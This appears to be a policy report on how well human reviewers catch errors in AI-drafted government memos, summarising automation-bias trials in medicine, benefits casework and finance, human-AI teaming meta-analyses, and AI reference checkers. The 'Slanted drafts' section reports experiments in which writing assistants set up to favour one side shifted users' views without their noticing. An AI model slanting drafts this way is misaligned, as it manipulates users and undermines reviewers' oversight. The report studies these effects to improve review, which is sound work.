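In the document task, staff answered questions about an insurer's report on its finances and risks. Those with AI scored 17 percent higher and finished 34 percent sooner. The gain in quality may be slightly overstated. Two of the questions could be read as asking for a yes or no, and 35 percent and 25 percent of the answers to them from people without AI were little more than that. Graders gave such answers 0 or 1 out of 4. The AI tool generally produced longer answers, so some of the improvement may come from length. Adjusting for people's backgrounds and first-round scores also narrows the gap from 0.32 to 0.23 points.

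In the data task, staff analysed a large insurance dataset, and graders compared their answers with known correct values. Staff with AI scored 12 percent lower than colleagues without it and saved no time. They lost 7.7 out of 40 points, roughly double the 3.5 their colleagues lost.

Many of the people who chose the data task were data professionals. The researchers assigned AI at random within the task, so this doesn't account for the result, but it limits what can be concluded from it. The staff without AI had an Excel file with pivot tables, a tool that people in data jobs know well, so the result may mean only that skilled analysts do better with a familiar spreadsheet than with an unfamiliar chatbot. Among the staff with AI, those with more experience of such tools scored higher. About a quarter of participants dropped out, and the AI tools failed for up to three hours at a time during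 the trial week, which makes all the figures less certain.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues surveyed participants afterwards. Of the AI users who replied, a third said they had used the tool's responses as their final answers, and half said they had combined them with their own knowledge. Others said they had checked the responses against their own reading of the document. Only 51 people answered the survey, and careful users may have been more willing to reply. Still, many staff seem to have known they should check the tool's work, yet on the data task they did worse than colleagues who had no AI.

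### The competence frontier

The weak spot differed between the two experiments. In the BCG brand case, GPT-4 got the numbers right and misjudged the interviews. At the Central Bank of Ireland, people with GPT-4o did better on text and worse on numbers. An official who had read only the BCG results might have told staff to use AI for data and be careful with documents, which would have been the wrong advice at the central bank.

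The competence frontier is hard to work with because two tasks that look equally difficult to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, and so can two parts of the same task. On the document task in Dublin, the AI group did well when one section of the report contained the answer and poorly when a good answer required information from throughout the report. The brand case similarly required consultants to connect a remark in an interview to a column in a spreadsheet. Policy analysis often involves combining information from different places in this way, and a reviewer cannot check that work one sentence at a time.

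Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a theoretical reason why the line might stay uneven as models improve. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, imagines all possible tasks laid out along a line. The model knows the right answer at scattered points and has to estimate in between. If the nearest known points are *a* and *b*, the expected squared error on a task at *x* is

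(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

This is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and it grows with the width of the gap.

Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, and the long spans are the dangerous ones. Only half the spans are dangerous, but they make up 80 percent of the distance someone walks. In the same way, users run into a model's weak areas more often than a count of those areas would suggest, because the weak areas are wide.

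If the number of pillars doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the average span the walker experiences halves to 3.4 metres, so the bridge is much safer. But the walker still spends 80 percent of the crossing on the long spans. Similarly, a model with twice as much coverage makes smaller errors everywhere, but the errors remain concentrated in places the user can't see.

For an office with few reviewers, where the errors are matters at least as much as how many there are. If staff knew which paragraphs required the model to bridge a long gap in its knowledge, they could focus on those and skim the rest. Gans shows that a user with this knowledge can benefit from a model that would be too risky to use without it. Staff can learn some of this from experience, but slowly when their tasks differ in many ways, as policy questions do. An agency would learn more from testing a model on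 its own past memos, in a mix that matches its usual workload, than from a published average score.

This is all theory, based on assumptions that Gans chose partly for convenience, and it includes no measurements of actual models. But it fits the failures that Bengio and colleagues listed in February 2026, when leading systems still had trouble counting objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work. Newer models may have overcome some of these problems. Trouble recovering from errors matters most in a regulatory analysis, where a wrong assumption on page 10 can affect every cost estimate that follows.

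### Slanted drafts

In both experiments there was an answer key. A slanted draft is harder to test, because every sentence in it may be true.

Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. Others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested text as they typed and was set up to favor either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad. 500 independent judges found that posts written with the assistant leaned toward the view it was set up to favor. The opinions these participants gave in a survey afterwards, without the assistant, leaned the same way.

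Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested the same effect on other issues in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Across two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, participants' attitudes again moved toward the position in the suggestions. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. The researchers could not fully explain the shift by the information in the suggestions, so participants had not simply learned good arguments.

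These participants were members of the public who wrote briefly about topics they may not have thought much about, and they were surveyed immediately afterward. A career official with 15 years in railroad safety probably has firmer views. The results also apply more directly to an analyst who drafts with an AI assistant than to a reviewer who receives the finished memo. But agencies often rely on that analyst to catch a slant, and the analyst may share it by the time the draft is done. An on-screen warning to watch for bias would probably not help much.

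Checking the footnotes does not help the reviewer either. Suppose that 20 good studies have tested whether more frequent brake inspections prevent derailments. Twelve found that they do, and eight found no effect. An official who wants to drop a proposal for more frequent inspections asks a model for the case against it, and the draft cites only the eight. A diligent reviewer opens all eight and finds that each one exists and supports the sentence that cites it, but this check does not reveal the 12 studies that the draft left out.

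A search that doesn't start from the draft would reveal omissions. If the draft leaves out 12 of the 20 studies and the reviewer picks three of the 20 at random, the chance that at least one is missing from the draft is about 95 percent (1 minus 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18). One missing study does not prove that the draft is slanted, but it gives the reviewer a reason to ask why it was left out. This check takes much less work than reading the whole literature, but it requires a reviewer who knows where the studies are and can tell a good one from a bad one. It also fails if the reviewer's search has the same slant, which could easily happen if the reviewer asks the same model for further reading or reuses the draft's search terms.

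### From consultants to officials

The consultants were using AI to do a task, while a government reviewer gets a finished document. It isn't obvious who is better placed to catch mistakes. The consultants had the spreadsheet and the interviews, and they were responsible for the answer. A reviewer may have only the memo and an hour to read it, which should make a missed clue harder to find. But a reviewer's whole job is to look for mistakes, which the consultants hadn't been asked to do. Trials that plant errors in AI advice and count how many people catch them test review more directly.

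The consultants also could know nothing about the company beyond what was in the files, because it was fictional. The veteran brake engineer in the tank-car example, by contrast, might know enough to distrust a draft before opening a source. The experiment is therefore better evidence about offices that have lost their specialists and rely on able generalists than about offices that have kept their specialists.

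The size of the effect doesn't carry over to a whole office, because the researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Suppose 5 percent of an office's memos are like the brand case and its staff respond as the consultants with GPT-4 did. AI would then add about 0.7 wrong conclusions per 100 memos (0.05 × 13.9). At 30 percent, it would add about four. On the remaining memos, AI might well reduce mistakes, as it did on the document task in Dublin. To know whether AI helped overall, the office would need to know what percentage of its memos are like the brand case, and that changes with every new model.

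Current models are far stronger than GPT-4, and one of them might well solve the brand case. Consultants who followed its answer would then be right, and the same experiment might show AI improving accuracy. The 70.6 and 60 percent figures would be out of date, and so would any advice based on them about which tasks not to give to a model.

The BCG experiment would still be evidence about people even if models improved. The chance that a wrong conclusion gets through is the chance that the model is wrong multiplied by the chance that the reviewer accepts the error. Better models reduce the first chance, but the BCG results suggest that the second is well above zero, even for able people who have the evidence in front of them and a reason to care. A stronger model does not by itself make a reviewer more sceptical, and a long run of good drafts might make the reviewer less sceptical.

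The errors that remain may also be harder to find. More than four in five consultants working alone noticed the clue that GPT-4 missed, so a second reader with the interview notes would have had a good chance of catching the mistake. If a newer model catches everything that most people would catch, its remaining mistakes will include more that most people miss. Because AI ability is uneven across tasks, some will still be simple errors, such as a wrong unit or a misread table, which a generalist can find by checking the source. An office would need someone to find the others who knows the subject better than the consultants knew the clothing company.

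## How often trained reviewers catch errors in AI advice

Trials with planted errors resemble review more closely than the BCG experiment did. Researchers put errors into AI advice, give it to people who know the field, and count how often those people follow the wrong advice. Most of these trials are in medicine, where a case has a known right answer.

The measured drop in reviewers' accuracy when AI advice is wrong depends on the comparison group. If that group worked without AI advice, the gap is the harm done by the wrong advice, but it also includes the missed benefit of correct advice if the group received that instead.

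### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult their usual references, and could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations as the model produced them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

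Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct 90.5 percent of the time in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

That average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the second group had no planted error. If the whole adjusted gap came from the flawed cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on each. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70 percent of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30 percent were unaffected, those who consulted it scored about 40 points lower on a flawed case (28 divided by 0.7).

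The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have on their own. Wrong advice still misled physicians after 20 hours of training. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial can't show this because it had no group without the course.

Radiologists did even worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the experiment as the clearest estimate of automation bias in clinical work. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

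| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings, AI right | Correct ratings, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Beginners and veterans scored less than three points apart when the AI's suggestions were right, but almost 26 points apart when they were wrong. A manager who looked only at cases the AI got right might conclude that junior staff could check its work as well as veterans, and would discover the mistake only when the AI failed.

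### Caseworkers and food-benefit rules

The trial closest to government work comes from Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, and it did include people working alone. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for SNAP, the federal food-benefit program also known as food stamps. The caseworkers had about four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. (An elderly client can, but a younger one without a disability cannot.)

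Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so each caseworker's "chatbot" was between 53 and 100 percent accurate.

Caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly on their own. The questions were hard because the researchers based them on mistakes that state agencies make. Caseworkers' scores rose to 57 percent with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 percent of the time, and to 76 percent with the most accurate, which were right 96 to 100 percent of the time.

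The picture is worse for the questions on which the chatbot was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues compared answers to 35 questions that at least some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

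A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 60 percent on the easy questions, which most caseworkers would have answered correctly without a suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues round this figure to two-thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact figure is uncertain, but wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty. Across all 35 questions, caseworkers given a wrong suggestion scored slightly below the 20 to 25 percent they would have gotten by guessing at random.

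The same people also turned down a lot of good advice. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right could have scored 100 percent by copying it, but they scored 65 percent on hard questions. Caseworkers' accuracy began to lag behind the chatbot's once the chatbot was right about 80 percent of the time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust.

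Caseworkers trusted the chatbot both too much and too little because they could hardly tell when it was right. The correlation between the chatbot's accuracy and how accurate they thought it was came to 0.04, close to zero.

A rough calculation shows how little they discriminated. Suppose that a caseworker adopts the suggestion with probability *f* and otherwise answers as if alone, which gives a 38 percent chance of being right. Accuracy is then

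*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.38 when the suggestion is correct, and (1 − *f*) × 0.38 when it is wrong.

To match the observed 72.9 and 18.5 percent, *f* has to be about 56 percent for correct suggestions and 51 percent for wrong ones, which means caseworkers adopted good advice only slightly more often than bad advice. If told to be more sceptical, they would probably catch more errors but also reject more correct answers, so they needed a better way to tell good advice from bad.

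According to the table, the chatbot would have to be right about 81 percent of the time on easy questions, but only 17 percent on hard ones, for caseworkers to do as well with it as without it. This assumes that people respond the same way to good and bad chatbots, which is reasonable here because caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions and their agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. The AI helped most on the questions staff knew least about, where an agency can also least expect them to notice its mistakes.

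Caseworkers took about as long with the suggestions as without them, a median of about 37 seconds per question compared with 38. Over a third of participants failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. The results for attentive participants pointed the same way.

### Errors that take effort to find or correct

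Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a task similar to checking the figures in a memo. Their 2,784 participants were online crowdworkers in the United States, not trained reviewers. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Every table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the participant had to decide whether the figure was right. The source was on the same screen as the figure, an advantage most reviewers don't have.

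How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type:

- They caught 82 percent of miscopied numbers, such as one with two digits confused.
- They caught about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions.
- They caught only 31 percent of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. A summary of those rules was at the bottom of every screen.

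In a government draft, a miscopied accident count is like the first of these, and a real count of something else is like the last. Reviewers may therefore correct many small slips and still miss a figure that makes the cost estimate meaningless. Their corrections could even make the document look better checked than it is.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Some participants only had to mark it as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. Those who had to enter the right figure rejected slightly fewer figures and let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 percent against 66. That difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics.

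It could matter more in an office, where fixing an error takes longer than typing a number. If the brake engineer in the tank-car example questions a cost estimate in an office that expects whoever raises a problem to solve it, the engineer may have to rebuild the cost model. Letting reviewers send back a figure with only the reason they doubt it would reduce the incentive to stay quiet.

Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus of 75 pence for finishing in the top tenth for accuracy. It made no difference, though it may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate anyone. Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make people more careful later, either. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall.

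### Right answers that people gave up

A reviewer who makes an error after seeing AI advice might have made it anyway. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Stuck on Suggestions* by testing the same people twice. They asked 28 pathology professionals, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model that was highly accurate on about half of the images.

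The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because 25 percent is the minimum for a certain kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert moved an estimate across that threshold to agree with the model. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38, or about 7 percent of all the assessments with AI. That rate is in line with the 6 to 11 percent that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical research. AI still brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average.

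The 7 percent figure measures something different from the mammogram results, so it doesn't show that these experts did much better. The 560 assessments include many in which the model was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so there was no correct judgment for the AI to overturn. If, for example, the expert was right and the model wrong in a quarter of the assessments, the experts would have given up a correct answer in 38 of 140 cases, or 27 percent. Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI, though, because people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers.

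Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They gave up a correct answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their average error in those cases was larger with it, at 27.8 percentage points against 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more common. The difference in average error could be chance, however, because it is only about 1.3 standard errors, with 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors. The evidence is firmer that the experts gave the model's estimate more weight under time pressure.

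### Wrong advice from a person

These results may have little to do with AI in particular. People make more mistakes when given wrong information, and a wrong suggestion from a respected colleague might have misled the physicians in Pakistan just as badly. That trial had no group that received human advice, so it can't rule this out.

Other experiments suggest that the sceptic is largely right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises work by Gaube and colleagues, who gave participants clinical advice written entirely by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate under either label.

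In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in which participants saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, the last of which involved 1,345 civil servants.

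Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe this as no evidence of automation bias. However, they compared one kind of adviser with another, so civil servants may accept bad advice equally often from both.

If the label "AI" made reviewers accept wrong advice, hiding it or warning staff about it might help. But if people tend to accept any competent-looking advice, the agency has to change how it presents the draft and what other material it gives them. The objection also doesn't show that AI drafting is harmless, since a model's draft gives a supervisor fewer clues to its errors than an analyst's does.

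### Experts doing their own kind of work

Researchers disagree about how strong automation bias is among people who know what they are doing. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for a reason why results conflict. They counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used experts on tasks outside their normal work. Three studies of experts doing their own kind of work found a much weaker effect, and all four that found none were also of this kind. (Five, two and three make ten, so one of the counts must be off.)

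Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no reason to check the advice. This is a good argument against applying results from crowdworkers, like those in the emissions experiment, directly to career officials. But it doesn't explain why even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong. *From model failure to system harm* describes another trial, in which systematically biased AI cut the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points.

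More recent evidence also supports the view that expertise protects people from wrong AI advice. In August 2026, Nature Medicine published an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from lead author Orson Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Experienced doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students, who had textbook knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than the doctors did.

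Xu's explanation is that experts can compare the AI's reasons with what they already know, while less experienced people treat those reasons as part of the evidence. This would also explain why years of experience made little difference in the food-benefit trial. Those caseworkers advise clients on a dozen or more programs, and only 4 percent said they were very familiar with the material in the questions. Their years in a related job apparently gave them little to compare the chatbot's answer with.

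Results from the military are also encouraging, though harder to interpret. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which could be wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they had read that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference.

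Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets were better at the task, since someone who is usually right has less reason to change an answer. In the practice rounds, before receiving any advice, cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52 percent, barely better than chance. This explanation would also fit the medical results better than a general resistance to AI would.

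### Forming a view before reading the draft

Even the doctors in the skin experiment deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before making their own judgment, especially if an explanation came with it. Xu had expected this less in experienced clinicians than in the public. Ziadeh and Knoche cite several other studies in which people used AI more appropriately and decided more accurately if they had first formed their own hypothesis.

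A reviewer usually reads an AI-drafted memo's recommendation and reasons before forming an opinion, which is the order that caused the trouble. A radiologist can look at the image before turning on the AI's suggestion, but the reviewer may have only the draft.

An office could change the order with little extra work. Before the brake engineer opens the draft, the safety office could supply the question and the main accident data and ask for half a page on which inspection methods the rule should compare, roughly what each would cost, and which evidence would settle the matter. The engineer would then read the draft alongside those notes, which would give them a chance to notice missing considerations. If the notes list four methods and the draft has three, for example, the missing one is obvious. Nobody tested this procedure in the trials described here, and a generalist's half page might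 be too thin to reveal much.

The evidence for other remedies is weaker. The 457 clinicians also saw visual explanations of what the AI was responding to, but these did not significantly protect them from its errors. Adding explanation may also be the wrong approach for memos, which already consist mostly of explanation.

Warnings also have a poor record, both in the autocomplete experiments and in other research. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence that warnings work, and that a warning can make people distrust accurate advice as well. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" also gives a reviewer no information about which paragraph to doubt.

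Gosciak and colleagues are more hopeful about quoting the relevant policy verbatim beside each answer so that a caseworker can check it. They are now testing whether this improves accuracy. It should work best for questions like the medical-travel deduction, which one passage can answer. It would help less with a cost estimate, because no single passage shows that the estimate's method is sound. Staff would also need time and motivation to read the quotation.

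### From scans and benefit questions to policy memos

Wrong advice strongly affects people who are unsure of the subject. Caseworkers given a wrong suggestion were right about half as often as when they worked alone, and inexperienced radiologists were right a quarter as often as when the suggestion was correct. Expertise considerably reduces this effect, though the protection ranged from nearly complete among the doctors in the skin experiment to partial among the veteran radiologists. Bengio and colleagues report that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so no single percentage will apply to every office.

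Some policy work resembles the tasks in these studies. Answering a SNAP question requires applying a rule to a particular person, which is similar to deciding whether a statute covers a certain kind of tank car. The written cases in Pakistan resemble a short briefing memo, because the physicians had to weigh evidence for and against several possibilities and propose a next step. Reading mammograms is less like policy work, because radiologists judge the images by eye and have no cited sources to check.

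Reviewers of memos have some advantages over the people in these trials. They can look up sources and ask colleagues, whereas the caseworkers had to answer without outside help. They may also have more time. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and a memo reviewer may have days. But an engineer with an hour to review a 200-page draft has 18 seconds per page.

In other ways, a memo is harder to review. A caseworker deciding whether to accept one suggested answer knows what to check, but a regulatory analysis may contain hundreds of statements, and the reviewer has to choose which ones to check. Policy questions also rarely have a known correct answer, so a reviewer who misses an error may never find out and has little chance to learn from it.

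These trials also tested mostly errors of commission, in which the AI gave a wrong diagnosis, rating or number that people could accept or reject. The catch rates from medicine and benefits work are therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers notice missing considerations or slanted selection. Reviewers could well catch those less often.

An agency could get better figures for its own staff by doing what the researchers did. It could take old memos with known errors, add a few more errors of each kind, including omissions, and give the memos to reviewers with the usual deadline. It should also include some sound memos, since the caseworkers' results show that people who reject more errors may also reject more good work.

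## Whether better models or AI checkers can replace human review

A reviewer who rejects sound work can leave a document worse than the model wrote it, and this becomes more likely as drafts improve. Suppose the model's conclusion is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong conclusions but spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The reviewer then changes overall accuracy by

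(1 − *a*)*c* − *as*

A reviewer who corrects half of a model's mistakes fixes 10 conclusions in every 100 when the model is right 80 percent of the time. The review still improves the results even if the reviewer also makes nine of the 80 correct conclusions wrong. When the model is right 98 percent of the time, the reviewer fixes only one conclusion in 100, and making a single correct one wrong cancels the gain. An office might then get better results by sending the drafts out unreviewed.

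### Adding a person to a stronger machine

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors made this argument about doctors in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They expect AI working alone to be ready for some medical tasks by 2030, and they think people who keep correcting it will probably make its results worse, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They cite a set of 377 hard cases in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first 60 percent of the time. Twenty internists did so 15.9 percent of the time on 302 of those cases. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that for now "physicians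 have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

The essay relies heavily on a meta-analysis of older systems, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone. The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

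One of the pooled studies shows both outcomes. It used the same kind of screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, have no good basis for overruling an AI that can tell them apart.

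The same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), drawing on 420 papers. They again found that people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 comparisons in which researchers had also tested the AI alone. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any one office. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so the meta-analysis is itself AI-drafted analysis with a light human check.

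Reviews of medical research partly support this. Peng Liu and colleagues pooled 52 clinical studies in 2025 and found that AI helped clinicians, but that clinicians using AI rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed clinicians' use of language models in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone. AI also improved the quality of clinicians' documentation, the task closest to writing memos, but factual error rates remained around 26 to 36 percent.

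Neither review shows that adding a person always lowers accuracy, although single experiments can give that impression. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians scored 76 percent with access to it and 74 percent without.

### Analysis without an answer key

In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's suggestion and made the final choice, so if they wrongly overruled the AI, the result was wrong. But when a memo reviewer doubts a draft's reading of a statute, someone can check the statute before changing the draft. A mistaken objection then takes half an hour to resolve but doesn't make the memo less accurate. An office that requires evidence for each correction can therefore keep *s* low even with an excellent model, at least for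 errors that can be checked against a source.

A second difference is that an agency often cannot tell whether its model is better than its reviewers. Researchers can compare a diagnosis with the patient's confirmed disease. In the tank-car example, nobody will know for years, if ever, whether the draft estimated the cost of extra inspections correctly. To show that the model does better alone, the agency would need a sample of the model's work marked by the same experts it hoped to do without. Some questions in a memo also have no correct answer, such as how much cost to the railways a given drop in risk is worth.

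The kind of task matters too. About 85 percent of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks that involved choosing among fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, people and AI together scored 0.19 higher than the better of the two alone, though that could be chance. In the 2026 update, people and AI working alone performed about equally well on creative tasks, so the premise that AI is far ahead is weaker there.

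Emanuel's argument therefore applies best to frequent, similar decisions with a right answer, and less well to a dozen unrelated rules a year. The caseworkers who answered food-benefit questions were less accurate than their most accurate chatbots, and an agency could measure that gap and act on it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it suggests asking which checks a person should do before asking whether a person is needed at all.

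### When errors become rare

As models improve, reviewers come across fewer errors, and people miss a larger share of what they rarely see. Researchers call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screening and radiology. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied it with images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous.

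They first reanalysed a laboratory study of students. When only 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1 percent of those images on average. Taking a majority vote slightly raised the miss rate. If each person independently misses a cancerous image with probability *m*, a majority vote of three people misses it with probability *m*²(3 − 2*m*), which is 51.6 percent when *m* is 51.1 percent. Adding voters helps only when each voter is right more often than wrong.

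A field experiment followed, with 290 users of an app that pays prizes for labelling medical images. It varied how common cancerous cells seemed to users, while the share of unlabelled images showing them stayed at 20 percent. A third of the images users saw had known answers, and the app gave feedback on those. For about half of the users, 20 percent of the feedback images were cancerous, and these users missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled set. The other users, for whom half of the feedback images were cancerous, missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

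These miss rates don't carry over to memos, which people read for hours rather than seconds, but the remedy might. The field experiment suggests that planting errors and giving quick feedback could keep reviewers looking for mistakes and measure how many they catch. An office can't turn a third of its memos into tests, but it could plant errors in single paragraphs and remove them before the document goes out.

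A lower catch rate can still go with a better result. Take an office that reviews 1,000 memos a year and replaces its model with a better one (the numbers are invented):

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Memos with a serious error | 200 (20%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share that reviewers miss | 10% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 180 | 14 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 6 |

Although reviewers are now three times as likely to miss an error, the number of errors that get through falls from 20 to 6. The escape rate, the probability that a document still contains an undetected serious error after review, drops from 2 percent to 0.6 percent. Even if reviewers caught nothing, 20 errors would get through, the same as before. This is the best argument for relaxing review, and it is strong with these numbers.

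But the count treats all errors as equally harmful. The office would be worse off if the six remaining errors each did more than 3.3 times as much damage as one of the old 20. That could happen, because a better model tends to eliminate obvious mistakes. A wrong assumption about how brakes fail in cold weather, for example, can do more harm than 20 wrong dates.

It also treats errors as separate events. An average of 20 a year could mean 20 unrelated errors every year, or one misread statute that appears in 200 memos once a decade. Ten analysts would be unlikely to misread the statute in the same way in the same month, but a single model could make the same mistake in every memo that cites the statute. An advantage of this repetition is that if any reviewer notices the mistake, the office can search for the other 199 memos. But if no reviewer knows that the law has changed, the office will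 send out all 200 with the mistake in them.

Finally, the office may use a better model to write more memos. At 5,000 a year and the same rates, 30 errors would get through, more than under the old model.

### What AI checkers catch

If people are poor at finding rare errors, a second model could check for them instead, since it doesn't get bored and can read every line. How well this works depends heavily on the kind of error.

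Invented references are the easiest errors for AI checkers to catch. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models and lookup tools on real and fabricated references, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 caught about 92 percent of the fabricated ones. But it also flagged too many real ones. An audit found that 27 references originally counted as fabricated were real, and Sonnet flagged 19 of them, while Anthropic's Opus flagged eight. Systems that combined a model with database searches caught most fabrications with few false alarms, although *HALLMARK* treats that result as an upper bound.

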